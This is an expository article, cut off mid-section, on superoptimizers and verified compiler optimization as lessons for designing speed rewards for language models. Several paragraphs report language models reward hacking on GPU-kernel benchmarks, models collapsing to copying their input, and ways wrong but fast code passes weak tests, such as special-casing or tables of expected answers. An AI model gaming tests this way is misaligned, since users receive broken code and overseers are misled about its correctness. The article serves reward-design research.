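# Superoptimizers and verified program optimization as precedents for rewarding AI systems for faster code

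## Making code faster without changing what it does

A superoptimizer takes a short piece of code and searches for the best sequence that computes the same function. Best usually means fastest, sometimes shortest. Massalin (1987) introduced the word in *Superoptimizer* for a program that tried combinations of machine instructions, shortest first, until one matched the original code's behavior. Compiler researchers have built many others since.

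All of them had to deal with the fact that a computation gets faster when it skips part of its work. AI developers now reward language models for writing fast code, and a model can easily raise its reward the same way. The methods the older field used to check rewrites and measure their speed are therefore directly relevant to designing these rewards, as are the cases where those methods failed.

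### Instructions, compilers and the price of a division

A processor carries out instructions that each do one small thing, such as adding two numbers, copying a value, or jumping to another point in the program if some number is zero. Most instructions work on registers, a small set of storage slots inside the processor that typically hold 32 or 64 bits each. Assembly language is the readable notation for these instructions. Few programmers write much of it by hand. They write in a language such as C, which a compiler translates into machine code. The compiler first translates the program into an intermediate representation (IR), which is simpler than C and largely independent of the processor, and does much of its optimizing there. Superoptimizer researchers have worked on the IR of LLVM, the open-source framework behind the Clang compiler, more than on any other IR.

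Some instructions take much longer than others. On an average x86 processor, the type found in most PCs and servers, an addition takes one clock cycle, a multiplication about three, and a division up to a hundred (Godbolt, 2025, *Division*). These times also depend on the processor model. A 64-bit division could take 96 cycles on Intel's Skylake chips and takes at most 18 on the later Alder Lake.

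So a compiler has good reason to avoid division where it can. Suppose a C program computes x / 512, where x is a signed 32-bit integer. Since 512 is 2^9, moving the bits of x nine places to the right looks like a cheap substitute, and many programmers would write x >> 9 without a second thought. It gives wrong answers for most negative numbers. C rounds a quotient toward zero, so -1 / 512 is 0, whereas the shift rounds down and gives -1. Godbolt shows the code that the compiler produces instead (the input is in register edi, the answer goes into eax):

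```
test   edi, edi         ; note whether x is negative
lea    eax, [rdi+511]   ; eax = x + 511
cmovns eax, edi         ; if x is not negative, eax = x after all
sar    eax, 9           ; shift right by nine bits
```

Adding 511 first makes negative numbers round up. For example, -1 becomes 510, and shifting 510 right by nine places gives 0. Three of the four instructions exist only to get the negative numbers right. If the programmer makes the division unsigned, negative numbers cannot occur, so the single shift is correct and the compiler uses it.

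### Same results, less time

An optimizer takes a piece of code, the original, and proposes a rewrite that must give the same results in less time.

Let f(x) be what the original program computes on input x, and let g(x) be what the rewrite computes. The two are equivalent if g(x) = f(x) for every allowed input x, so equivalence can depend on which inputs are allowed. For example, x >> 9 is equivalent to x / 512 over the non-negative signed 32-bit integers, but not over all signed 32-bit integers. An optimizer may therefore replace the division with the shift only if it can establish from the surrounding code that x is never negative.

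In practice, compilers work with a one-sided version of equivalence called refinement, because some inputs have no required result. The C standard sets no requirement for what happens when a program divides by zero or a signed addition overflows. A compiler may assume that such undefined behavior never occurs. According to *ALIVe*, a post on compiler researcher John Regehr's blog about a tool for checking LLVM optimizations, new code refines old code when it has the same effect on all inputs that do not trigger undefined behavior. For signed x, a compiler may therefore replace the comparison x + 1 > x with "true". The two can differ only at the largest integer, where the addition overflows. The reverse replacement would be an error, because "true" is defined for every x and the comparison is not.

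The requirement that the code run faster can't be stated as precisely, because running time depends on the processor, the data, and what else the machine is doing. An optimizer can run the rewritten code and time it, which is slow and noisy, or it can use a cost model, a formula or learned predictor that estimates the time without running anything. The Skylake and Alder Lake figures show how easily such a model goes out of date.

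### What a superoptimizer adds to a compiler

An ordinary compiler improves code by applying many transformations that its developers wrote by hand. In peephole optimization, a typical example, the compiler slides a small window over the instructions and replaces each sequence that matches a pattern in a table with a shorter or faster one that has the same effect. This works on programs of any size, but it finds only the improvements that someone thought to put in the table. Massalin pointed out that the result is usually not optimal in either space or speed.

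A superoptimizer searches for better instruction sequences instead of looking them up in a table. *A Synthesizing Superoptimizer* (Sasnauskas, Chen and colleagues, 2017), which describes a system named Souper, lists the parts of a superoptimizer: a search procedure, a cost function and an equivalence verifier. The search can find sequences that no expert would have written down, but it takes a lot of computation. With 100 possible instructions at each position, a sequence of five instructions has ten billion possibilities, and each additional instruction multiplies that number by 100.

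The change matters even more for correctness. A developer who adds a rule to a peephole table ideally has an argument for why the rule is right, but a candidate found by search comes with none. Only the check can establish whether the candidate is a clever identity or just a short sequence that computes the wrong thing.

### A weighted sum or a gate

There are two basic ways to tell a search that it should want both correctness and speed. One is a weighted sum. Measure the error of a rewrite r and its runtime, choose a positive number a, and

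minimize error(r) + a × time(r).

The other is a gate:

reward(r) = time(original) / time(r) if r is correct, and 0 otherwise.

Under the weighted sum, a gain in speed can make up for an error. In the earlier example of division by 512, suppose each instruction takes one cycle and the error is the fraction of inputs with a wrong answer. The compiler's four instructions have error 0 and time 4. The bare shift has time 1 and is wrong on every negative number that is not a multiple of 512, so its error is about 0.499. The lower score wins. With a = 0.1, the correct code scores 0.4 and the shift 0.599, so the search selects the correct code. With a = 0.2, the scores are 0.8 and 0.699, so it selects the shift, which is wrong on about half of inputs. In general, a faster but wrong rewrite wins when a times the cycles saved exceeds its error.

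In principle, the sum could act as a correctness gate if a, the weight on speed, were small enough that every correct rewrite ranked above every wrong one. For a rewrite that saves three cycles and is wrong on one input out of 2^32, a would have to be below about 8 in 100 billion. But this relies on measuring an error rate of one in four billion, and a search that could do that could apply a gate directly.

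Under the gate, the bare shift earns nothing, however fast it runs. But a rewrite with one wrong bit earns the same zero as random instructions, so the reward gives no guidance to a search that has not yet found a correct program. This is the main argument for a weighted sum, and it is why STOKE, a later superoptimizer, combines correctness and speed in one cost function during the search but counts only a rewrite with zero error as a result. A gate can also encourage a model to leave programs unchanged. In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained language models to speed up programs with a reward of this form, which gave a score of 1 for returning the input unchanged. Under two standard training methods, the models settled on copying the input.

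Even so, the direct comparison available for language models favors the gate. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on competitive-programming problems under several rewards. With one way of scoring speed, 47.6% of the model's programs were correct after training with a gate, compared with 35.8% after training with an additive blend. A reward for speed alone reduced the figure to zero.

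### What tests miss

The gate stops speed from making up for errors only if the correctness check catches every wrong rewrite. The check that takes the least compute is a test filter, which runs the rewrite on some inputs and compares its outputs with the original's. If a rewrite is wrong on a fraction p of all inputs, it passes n independent random tests with probability (1 - p)^n.

Random testing works very well for badly wrong code. A rewrite that fails on half of all inputs passes 32 tests about twice in ten billion tries. But one that is wrong on 1% of inputs passes with probability 0.99^32, about 0.725, and catching it with 99% probability takes 459 tests. If a rewrite takes one 32-bit input and is wrong for only one value, 32 different random tests find the error with probability 32/2^32, about 7.5 in a billion. Testing every input is sometimes possible. At ten million tests a second,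 testing all 2^32 values of one 32-bit input takes about seven minutes, but testing every combination of two such inputs takes about 58,000 years.

Such errors don't always look suspicious. Godbolt's companion post, *Multiplying our way out of division*, explains how compilers replace the division of an unsigned 32-bit number x by ten with a multiplication by 3,435,973,837 and a right shift of 35 places. This multiplies x by slightly more than one tenth. The excess adds less than 1/40 to the quotient, and the fractional part of x/10 is never more than 9/10, so rounding down always gives the right answer.

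Multiplying by 1,717,986,919 and shifting by 34 places instead gives code that looks just as plausible and runs just as fast, but the excess can now reach 0.15. As a result, the answer is one too high for every input ending in 9 from 2,863,311,539 upward. That is about one input in thirty, so the rewrite passes 32 uniformly random tests about one time in three. If the tester draws only numbers below two billion, a range that would seem generous for most purposes, the rewrite passes every test.

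These figures are for one candidate, but a search tries many. Among a million rewrites that are each wrong on 1% of inputs, about 725,000 should pass 32 random tests. Handling a rare case correctly usually takes extra instructions, as it did with the negative numbers above, so keeping the fastest rewrite that passes tends to select one that omits such cases, even without any intent to cheat. If the gate is a fixed set of tests, the goal of the search is the fastest program that passes them, which for a long computation may well be a table of the expected answers.

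Language models now work under gates of this kind. *RLPF* (Jing, Cui and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with a reward that gives credit for speed only to programs that pass their tests, because runtime is "meaningful only after a program is correct". Other systems leave the model unchanged and have it revise code repeatedly to improve its speed score. Some models have engaged in reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward in a way that defeats its purpose. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had seven leading models write fast GPU kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors, and found that shortcuts tied to the particular test inputs affected 11.6% of the problems. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, flagged 14.5% of an AI agent's kernel submissions for reward hacking, which includes tricks that exploit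 the timing as well as the tests.

### Searching for an input that breaks the rewrite

An equivalence checker tries to cover all inputs at once. It translates the original and the rewrite into a logical formula in which the input is an unknown, and passes the formula to an SMT solver, an automatic theorem prover for statements about machine words, arrays and the like (the letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories"). The query has this form:

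does any input x exist for which f(x) ≠ g(x)?

If the solver finds such an x, that x is a counterexample, and the rewrite is wrong. If the solver shows the formula is unsatisfiable, meaning that no such x exists, the two programs agree on every input. Sasnauskas and colleagues describe this as the standard technique, and Souper uses it.

A solver can check a rewrite for all four billion 32-bit inputs without trying each one, as a small example from *ALIVe* shows. The original code shifts a 32-bit number left by 29 places and then right by 29. The rewrite keeps the lowest three bits and clears the others (a bitwise AND with 7). In the original, the left shift pushes out all but the lowest three bits, and the right shift brings those three back with zeros above them. Both versions therefore copy bits 0 to 2 from the input and set bits 3 to 31 to zero, so no input makes their outputs differ.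 If the rewrite used 15 instead of 7, the solver could return 8 as a counterexample, since the original gives 0 for that input and the rewrite gives 8.

Conditions on the input go into the same formula. For example, x / 512 ≠ x >> 9 has a solution at x = -1. Adding the condition x ≥ 0 leaves no solutions, so replacing the division with the shift is safe wherever that condition holds. For refinement, the query is whether there is an allowed input on which the original has defined behavior and the rewrite either has undefined behavior or gives a result that the original could not.

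A checker is sound if, under its stated assumptions, it never accepts a wrong rewrite. The checker must be able to express the code as a formula, and the formula must describe each instruction accurately. Sasnauskas and colleagues considered the solvers of their day more than able to handle optimizations of tens to hundreds of instructions. But of five well-known routines for counting the 1-bits in a number, Souper could prove only the first three equivalent. The fourth has a loop, which Souper would have to unroll completely, and the fifth reads a table from memory, but Souper does not model memory. A solver may also run out of time before it finds a proof or a counterexample, in which case the safe choice is to keep the original code.

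## Massalin's superoptimizer and the first automatic check after testing

The first version of Massalin's superoptimizer proved that its rewrites were correct. The proofs took so long that Massalin replaced them with tests. Almost twenty years later, other researchers added a proof for the candidates that passed the tests.

Massalin's superoptimizer works on machine code for the Motorola 68020, a 1980s processor, and uses only the instructions listed in a table. It tries shorter sequences first, so the first match it finds is the shortest program possible with those instructions.

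The superoptimizer also used program length as its measure of speed. In a newsgroup post, *Re: Superoptimizer*, Massalin (1997) explained that length was the easiest measure to implement and that it corresponded exactly to running time for the instructions in the search.

### Forty programs a second or fifty thousand

The original check, which Massalin called the boolean test, expresses each bit of a program's output as a logical formula over the bits of its input. It then expands the formula into a list of the input combinations that make that bit 1. Two programs are equivalent if their lists match. The test is exact, but even an addition can produce a list of around 2^31 entries. Even after Massalin reduced its memory use, the test checked only about 40 programs a second, which was enough to find programs of up to three instructions.

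The replacement was a test filter that ran each candidate directly on the processor with a few chosen inputs. Most wrong programs failed on the first or second input, so the filter could test 50,000 programs a second. With 100 instructions to choose from, testing the million possible three-instruction sequences would take about seven hours at the old rate and 20 seconds at the new one. With the filter, Massalin's program could find 12-instruction sequences in several hours, and the practical limit was about 13 instructions.

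Even with fast testing, trying every sequence of 12 instructions would take about 231 days if there were only ten choices for each instruction, because that makes a trillion sequences. Massalin therefore had the superoptimizer skip any sequence containing a stretch of instructions that a shorter one could replace, since the shortest program can't contain such a stretch. For example, copying Y back to X right after copying X to Y is redundant. A table of bits records these cases, with one dimension for each instruction in the stretch, so a single lookup can reject a candidate. A person can fill in the table, or the superoptimizer can do it using the slow boolean test. A wrong entry could make the superoptimizer miss the shortest program, but not accept an incorrect one.

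### The sign of a number in four instructions

Massalin's main example is the signum function, which returns 1 for a positive number, -1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. The C compiler of the time produced nine instructions for it. Most programmers would have needed eight, and clever ones six, including conditional jumps. The superoptimizer found four instructions with no jumps at all (the input is in register d0, the answer goes into d1):

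```
add.l  d0,d0    ; d0 = d0 + d0
subx.l d1,d1    ; d1 = d1 - d1 - carry
negx.l d0       ; d0 = 0 - d0 - carry
addx.l d1,d1    ; d1 = d1 + d1 + carry
```

The trick lies in the carry flag, a single bit in the processor that each of these instructions sets to 1 if an addition overflows the top of the register or a subtraction has to borrow. Three inputs show how it works:

| After | x = -5 | x = 0 | x = 7 |
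|---|---|---|---|
| add.l d0,d0 | d0 = -10, carry 1 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = 14, carry 0 |
| subx.l d1,d1 | d1 = -1, carry 1 | d1 = 0, carry 0 | d1 = 0, carry 0 |
| negx.l d0 | d0 = 9, carry 1 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = -14, carry 1 |
| addx.l d1,d1 | d1 = -1, carry 1 | d1 = 0, carry 0 | d1 = 1, carry 0 |

The first instruction doubles the number, which moves its sign bit into the carry flag. The second uses that bit to set d1 to -1 or 0, whatever d1 held before. The third sets the carry flag for any nonzero input, and the fourth combines the carry with d1.

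Massalin chose the test inputs by hand. The first three for signum were -1000, 0 and 456, which quickly eliminate programs that always return the same answer, always return the same sign, or just return their input. The next tests were every number from -1024 to 1024. *TOAST* (Brain, Crick and colleagues, 2006) compares signum with a sequence that returns 1 for zero and is right for every other input. Random tests would almost never find that error, but Massalin's second test, 0, catches it.

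### Why no wrong program turned up

Massalin originally planned to run the boolean test on every program that passed the test filter. But the formulas for most interesting programs did not fit in memory, and programs that passed the filter very rarely failed the boolean test. So Massalin dropped the boolean test and read the resulting programs instead, which was manageable for programs of 4 to 13 instructions. At publication, Massalin had "yet to find an incorrect program".

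Checking a program by reading it can also miss cases. Massalin writes that the third instruction of the signum program sets the carry if and only if d0 is not zero. That explanation fails for the input -2^31, the lowest 32-bit number, which the tests also missed. Doubling this input leaves d0 at zero, so by Massalin's explanation the program should return -2. It actually returns -1, the right answer, because the carry from the previous step forces a borrow.

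Still, the good record was probably not just luck. Four instructions that work only on registers have no room to store 2,049 answers, so a program that gets them all right has usually computed the function. Brain and colleagues also observe that sequences which agree on a fairly small set of inputs tend to agree on all inputs. The number of tests helped too. Massalin's program could test a billion candidates in five and a half hours, and if each were wrong on 1% of inputs, about one would pass 2,049 random tests.

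Searching programs from shortest to longest gave some protection against special-casing. Code that recognizes the test inputs and returns stored answers is longer than a straightforward implementation of a simple function, so the search finds the straightforward one first. But when handling a rare case needs extra instructions, as in the division by 512, the search finds a shorter, incorrect program first and stops there unless a test covers that case.

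A candidate's test results also had no effect on which program the search tried next, even if the candidate had passed 2,000 tests before failing. STOKE's search, by contrast, moves toward candidates with better test results, and reinforcement learning makes a language model more likely to write whatever earned a reward. Both can therefore concentrate on wrong programs that happen to do well on the tests.

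None of this helps when the tests leave out a whole region of inputs, as the signum tests did. The 68020 also has 16-bit versions of the signum program's first and third instructions (add.w and negx.w). A program that used them instead would be just as short and would give the right answer for every number from -32,768 to 32,767, so it would pass all of Massalin's tests. But it would return -1 for 32,768 and be wrong on about half of all 32-bit inputs. If the search had included these instructions and reached this version first, only Massalin's reading of the program could have caught the error.

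One program in Massalin's appendix does behave this way outside its intended range. It divides by ten in seven 8-bit instructions, and Massalin asked only that it work from 0 to 99. It is correct up to 102 but returns 6 for 103.

Code with pointers was harder to check. A pointer can refer to any location in memory, so the boolean test would have to treat all of memory as part of the input. Even a 256-byte memory has 2^2048 possible contents. Massalin tried the test-based check on code with pointers, but the results were inconclusive, and the superoptimizer worked best when limited to registers.

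That limit also ruled out the most obvious way to cheat on speed. Massalin pointed out in the 1997 post that, with enough memory, a program can compute a complicated function in essentially constant time by looking up the answer in a table. A table of sines for every double-precision number would take 2^67 bytes. Massalin suggested adding a memory penalty to the running time, but noted that existing superoptimizers already avoided the problem because they did not search programs with internal tables. A language model writing ordinary code can use tables, so a speed reward has to account for them in its tests or in how it scores programs.

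### The GNU superoptimizer

*Eliminating Branches using a Superoptimizer and the GNU C Compiler* (Granlund and Kenner, 1992) described a more portable superoptimizer than Massalin's, which could search only for code that ran on its own machine. The GNU superoptimizer simulates each instruction in C, so it can search for code for a different processor, but a mistake in the simulation can produce a wrong result. It compares each candidate with the target function on random inputs, then on typical values and more random ones, without proving that the two are equivalent.

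Granlund and Kenner used it to remove conditional jumps, which can delay a processor, from the code that the GNU C compiler produced for IBM's RS/6000. For example, the statement "if b ≤ c, add 1 to a", with b and c unsigned, became a subtraction followed by an addition that includes the carry. All 16 comparisons they tried took at most three instructions. After talking with some of the processor's architects, they had expected that many of these comparisons would have no such sequence.

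They had never found an incorrect sequence either, but they told users to check each one by hand. The documentation that GNU distributes with the program gives the same warning and puts the practical limit on sequence length at about five instructions. *A Hacker's Assistant* (2008), the manual for a later superoptimizer called Aha!, also tells users to check that a solution works for all inputs. In *Denali* (2001), Joshi, Nelson and Randall objected to this approach: "Passing tests is not the same as being correct."

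The claim that the code was the best possible proved less reliable than the claim that it was correct. Massalin published a seven-instruction program for multiplying by 625, but Granlund and Kenner found a six-instruction one by using an address-calculation instruction that can multiply by five. They also learned that an upcoming version of the RS/6000 would drop three instructions from its hardware and emulate them in software. Their fastest code for signed comparisons used those instructions, so they ran the search again without them, and the resulting code was one instruction longer in each case.

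### A proof for the survivors

Reading every result by hand is impractical when there are thousands. *Automatic Generation of Peephole Superoptimizers* (Bansal and Aiken, October 2006) described a system that learns replacement rules for whole programs and proves each one automatically. A system that Brain and colleagues had published two months earlier also used sample inputs to search for candidates and then verified them.

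Bansal and Aiken do the slow search in advance. Their system collects short instruction sequences from compiled programs, then enumerates all sequences of up to three x86 instructions and looks for replacements for the collected ones. Massalin had reached 12 instructions with 10 to 15 hand-picked operations. Bansal and Aiken's system covers about 300 operations, which gives 162.1 billion sequences of length three. Counting sequences as the same if they differ only in register and constant names leaves 8.6 billion. Then removing instructions that a more efficient one can replace leaves 3.11 billion.

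To avoid comparing each of these with every collected sequence, the system computes a fingerprint for each sequence. It runs the sequence from two fixed, randomly chosen machine states and condenses the resulting registers, flags and memory into one number. Only sequences with the same fingerprint can be equivalent, so a table lookup finds the possible matches. One processor handles about 500,000 sequences a second, so all 3.11 billion take less than two hours.

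Each match then goes through 18 tests. One sets every bit of the starting state to zero, one sets every bit to one, and the other 16 use random starting states. If the two sequences still agree, a SAT solver looks for a counterexample. A SAT solver is a simpler relative of an SMT solver and works only on formulas of true-or-false variables, so the formula has to represent the registers and memory bit by bit. Writing the formulas for the Pentium's instructions took about two weeks.

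Whether two instruction sequences count as equivalent depends on the surrounding code. In one of their examples, three instructions compute c - a - 1 by subtracting a from c, copying the result into a's register and subtracting 1. The rewrite uses two instructions, which flip all the bits of a to give -a - 1 and then add c. Unlike the original, the rewrite leaves c's register unchanged, so it is a valid replacement only if no later instruction reads that register. The system stores this condition with the rule.

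Bansal and Aiken write that, "contrary to Massalin's experience", a number of pairs passed the tests and failed the proof. Almost all of these errors involved a loss of bits during the computation. Suppose the original code checks whether register a equals register b plus 1, and the rewrite always returns "no". The original also returns "no" on the all-zeros and all-ones inputs, and it has a one in four billion chance of returning "yes" on each random input, so the rewrite will almost certainly pass all 18 tests. Random tests also almost never make two pointers refer to the same memory location, so they miss code that fails only in that case.

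The two records don't really conflict, because Massalin had mostly worked with arithmetic on registers, where such coincidences matter less, and had no solver to check the longer programs for mistakes. The failures suggest that tests for a speed reward should deliberately include equal values and overlapping memory, since a few thousand more random inputs would hardly raise the chance of hitting those cases.

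Running the tests first also reduces the time spent on proofs, because fewer candidates need one. One of the solvers that Brain and colleagues tried took 0.15 seconds to prove that x + x equals 2x for 8-bit numbers and more than 14 hours for 24-bit numbers. Bansal and Aiken used a different kind of solver, but a check that slow would be impractical to run on billions of candidates.

Bansal and Aiken estimated speed with a cost model that first counts memory accesses and branches, then adds up approximate cycle counts from Intel's manuals. They had tried the processor's own performance counters, but the readings for short sequences varied too much from run to run. They used one of Massalin's pruning shortcuts only when optimizing for size, because every part of the shortest program must itself be as short as possible, but the fastest program can contain a part that would be slow on its own.

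The system learned around 2,100 replacements to make code faster and 3,000 to make it smaller. On small array-processing loops, the resulting code ran 1.7 to 10 times as fast as the GNU compiler's optimized output, partly because it used instructions that process several values at once. On full programs from the SPEC benchmark suite, the gain was 1 to 5% and varied between runs and machine configurations. Compared with Intel's own compiler, the gain was under 1%.

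A proved replacement can be reused with very little computation. Optimizing a complete benchmark program took less than two seconds, and rules learned only from the SPEC programs captured 97% of the optimizations in the Firefox browser. *EPSO* (2025) applies the same approach to BPF, a format for small programs that run inside the Linux kernel, and checks the rewrites with an SMT solver. The kernel accepts a BPF program only if it passes the kernel's safety verifier, so EPSO checks each candidate against those safety rules before testing it for equivalence.

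## STOKE: correctness and speed in one cost function

Bansal and Aiken's system tried every instruction sequence only up to length three, because each extra instruction multiplies the work. *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2013) describes STOKE, a superoptimizer that doesn't try every sequence. It makes random edits to a program and mostly keeps the ones that improve it. STOKE can find much longer programs this way, but they aren't guaranteed to be the best ones.

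STOKE works on x86-64 machine code without loops and chooses from a large subset of the processor's nearly 400 kinds of instruction. With 400 kinds, an 11-instruction program has about 4 × 10^28 possible forms, not counting the choice of registers. Trying them all at Massalin's rate of 50,000 programs a second would take more than 10^16 years.

STOKE searches by making small improvements, so it needs a score that ranks wrong programs against each other. The score also has to account for speed.

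### Scoring wrong programs

STOKE gives every rewrite R of an original T a cost, and searches for the rewrite with the lowest cost:

c(R; T) = eq(R; T) + perf(R; T)

The first term measures error and is zero only if the two programs are equivalent. The second estimates running time by adding up the typical latencies of the instructions, so fewer or quicker instructions give a lower cost. (The 2012 preprint has the sign of this term reversed, so minimizing the formula as printed would produce slower code.)

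STOKE measures a rewrite's error by running it on a set of tests, 32 by default, and counting the bits in which its results differ from the original program's, summed over all tests. If the right answer is 12 (1100 in binary), returning 14 (1110) adds 1 to the error and returning 3 (0011) adds 4. In the cost function, one wrong bit in one test counts as much as one unit of latency, roughly a clock cycle.

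STOKE runs each candidate in a sandbox, where it can read only the memory addresses the original read in the same test. Accessing any other address, raising a floating-point exception or reading an undefined value adds a penalty to the error. In the 2013 experiments these penalties were only 1 or 2, so an invalid memory access added no more to the error than a wrong bit. The tutorial in StanfordPL's *STOKE*, the documentation of the version the Stanford group later released, sets the penalty for such errors to 9,999.

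Counting wrong bits turned out to be too strict in one respect. A program may compute the right value but leave it in the wrong register, and a plain bit count gives no credit for that. Schkufza and colleagues illustrate this with four 4-bit registers, where the original leaves 1111 in register al:

| | al | bl | cl | dl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value after the rewrite | 0000 | 1000 | 1100 | 1111 |
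| Bits that differ from 1111 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Penalty for the wrong register | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The strict score is 4, the worst possible. The relaxed score is the lowest total, 1. On one benchmark, search with the relaxed score found a correct program, while search with the strict score did only slightly better than random search in the same time. With the relaxed score, a program can hold several half-finished computations in different registers and get credit for whichever is closest to correct.

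### Accepting a worse program

At each step, STOKE makes one of four random edits. It can change an instruction's operation but keep its operands, for example turning an addition into a subtraction. It can also change one operand, swap two instructions, or replace a whole instruction with either a random one or an empty slot. Programs have a fixed number of slots, 50 in the 2013 experiments, so emptying a slot deletes an instruction and filling one adds an instruction. In those experiments, about half of the edits changed an operand, and the other three kinds were equally common.

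If an edit lowers the cost or leaves it the same, STOKE keeps it. If the edit raises the cost from c(R) to c(R*), STOKE keeps it with probability

exp(-β × (c(R*) - c(R))).

With β = 0.1, the value Schkufza and colleagues used, STOKE keeps an edit that raises the cost by 1 about 90% of the time, compared with 37% for an increase of 10 and 0.7% for an increase of 50. This rule is a form of the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard method for drawing random samples. In the long run, the search visits each program with a frequency proportional to exp(-β × cost), so it visits the lowest-cost programs most often. The rule can be this simple because STOKE is as likely to propose an edit as the edit that undoes it.

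Suppose deleting an instruction saves three cycles but makes five bits wrong over the 32 tests. The cost rises by 2, so STOKE keeps the edit about 82% of the time, and a later edit may correct the five bits in fewer cycles than the deleted instruction took. A search that required a correct program at every step could not make this sequence of edits.

The same rule lets STOKE run fewer tests. STOKE draws the random number for accepting an edit before it runs the candidate, so it can calculate the highest cost it could accept. If the current cost is 100 and the number drawn is 0.5, the new cost must be below about 106.9, so STOKE can stop testing once the running total passes that. On one benchmark, this nearly tripled the number of candidates STOKE could try, to more than 50,000 a second at the peak.

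### A proof only after every test

An equivalence checker could supply the error term directly, returning 0 if it proves the two programs equivalent and 1 otherwise. But on the 2013 benchmarks the checker completed well below 100 proofs a second, while STOKE could run just under 500,000 tests a second, enough to run all 32 tests on about 15,600 candidates. *Stochastic program optimization* (2017), a summary of the journal version of the paper, reports that a later version of STOKE ran 1 to 10 million tests a second but still completed fewer than 1,000 proofs. An error term of only 0 or 1 would also not distinguish nearly correct programs from other wrong ones.

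STOKE therefore stages the check, and the error term in the cost function becomes:

- the total number of wrong bits plus penalties, if the rewrite fails any test
- 0, if it passes every test and the checker proves it equivalent
- 1, if it passes every test but the proof fails

A failed proof costs only as much as a single wrong bit. On that score alone, a wrong rewrite that passes all the tests and saves two cycles would beat the original. But the checker also returns a counterexample, and STOKE adds it to the tests. The rewrite now fails a test, and so does every other program that goes wrong on the same input. Schkufza and colleagues found that it took few failed proofs to build a set of tests that predicted correctness well. (Souper, the subject of the next section, makes much heavier use of counterexamples.)

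STOKE returns the lowest-cost program with zero error on its tests, because the lowest-cost program overall can be wrong. In an example from StanfordPL's tutorial, the original program counts the 1-bits in a number. Partway through the search, the lowest-cost program has a cost of 9, but it only clears one bit of its input and returns. STOKE also keeps track of the lowest-cost program that passes the tests, which has a cost of 15 at that point.

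A wrong program during the search does no lasting harm to STOKE, because the search eventually drops it and starts afresh for the next piece of code. In reinforcement learning, a strict check on the final programs would come too late to undo what the model had already learned from partial credit for wrong ones.

### Starting from random instructions

The first version of STOKE always started from the original program, which was unoptimized compiler output. It could usually make this code about as good as the output of gcc -O3, the GNU C compiler at a high optimization setting, but it rarely matched code written by experts.

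This is because expert code often uses a different method. To reach it by single edits, the search would have to build the new code next to the old and delete the old code only at the end, with the cost rising until then. The acceptance rule allows this, but the search would almost never do it.

Schkufza and colleagues therefore split the search into two phases. The synthesis phase starts from random instructions and ignores speed, so a program can't make up for errors by being short. The optimization phase starts from the original program and any correct programs synthesis found, and uses both terms of the cost function. In this phase, STOKE can again make temporary errors in exchange for speed. Each phase ran for 30 minutes on a cluster of 40 dual-core machines. STOKE then timed the programs whose cost was within 20% of the lowest and returned the fastest.

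The best-known result is a routine for Montgomery multiplication from the encryption library OpenSSL. The routine joins two 32-bit numbers, mh and ml, into one 64-bit number and multiplies it by another 64-bit number. Then it adds two more numbers, c0 and c1, and returns the 128-bit result in two registers. The code from gcc -O3 computes the product with four multiplications and adds up the pieces, which takes 27 instructions. STOKE's version takes 11:

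```
shl  rcx, 32     ; move mh to the upper half of rcx
mov  edx, edx    ; clear the upper half of rdx
xor  rcx, rdx    ; rcx = mh and ml joined together
mov  rax, rcx
mul  rsi         ; 128-bit product, upper half in rdx, lower in rax
add  rdi, r8     ; rdi = c0 + c1
adc  rdx, 0      ; add the carry to the upper half
add  rax, rdi
adc  rdx, 0
mov  r8, rdx     ; return the upper half
mov  rdi, rax    ; return the lower half
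```

STOKE's code is 1.6 times as fast as the gcc code and slightly faster than the assembly that OpenSSL's experts wrote by hand. No series of small improvements to the gcc code leads to it, because the single multiplication makes the code faster only after the other three are removed.

The second instruction copies edx, the lower half of rdx, to itself, which on x86-64 sets the upper half of rdx to zero. Without this instruction the program would be shorter and would still work whenever the upper half was already zero. If that held in every test, the wrong program would pass them all and score better because it is shorter. A checker that treats the upper half as unknown would find a counterexample.

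STOKE ran on 28 benchmarks, 25 of them from *Hacker's Delight*, a book of tricks for manipulating bits. On seven of the 28, it found a program that worked differently from the original. On most of the others, it roughly matched gcc and Intel's compiler. The clearest exception was a routine with a loop, where STOKE could optimize only the code inside the loop and produced slower code than gcc.

### When zero is almost right

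Synthesis failed on three of the *Hacker's Delight* programs. One of them rounds a number up to the next power of two. The answer always has a single 1-bit, so a program that ignores its input and returns zero is only one bit off. Over 32 tests with 32-bit answers, that program gets at most 32 of 1,024 bits wrong.

Programs that come much closer to a solution can score worse. For an input of 100, the right answer is 128, or 10000000 in binary. A common method subtracts 1, sets every bit below the highest 1-bit, and adds 1 at the end:

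| Program | Answer for 100 | In binary | Wrong bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns zero | 0 | 00000000 | 1 |
| Rounds down instead of up | 64 | 01000000 | 2 |
| Common method without the final addition | 127 | 01111111 | 8 |

The last program is one instruction away from being correct, but its error is eight times that of the zero program, which does nothing. To get from the zero program to a correct one, the search would have to pass through programs with higher and higher error until the final edit.

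The other two failures were similar. One program finds the next higher number with the same number of 1-bits, and zero is again a deceptively good answer. The other exchanges two groups of bits within a number, and the deceptively good answer is a small variation on returning the input unchanged.

All of this wasted search, but it did not lead STOKE to return a wrong program, because the zero program fails the tests and never reaches the proof step. On all three benchmarks, the optimization phase could still start from the original program, and it produced code about as fast as the compilers'.

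Schkufza and colleagues expected the same trouble with any complex computation that ends in a single yes or no, because the search can't measure how close an incomplete version is to being correct. Training a language model by giving it credit for each passed test has a similar weakness. If 90% of the tests for a problem expect "no", a program that always prints "no" gets 90% of the credit, while a nearly finished solution with one bad step may get less. Rewarding speed as well doesn't help, because a correct solution is unlikely to run faster than a program that only prints "no".

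### What the proof takes for granted

STOKE's checker relies on an SMT solver. To keep the proofs fast enough, Schkufza and colleagues made two simplifications with different risks.

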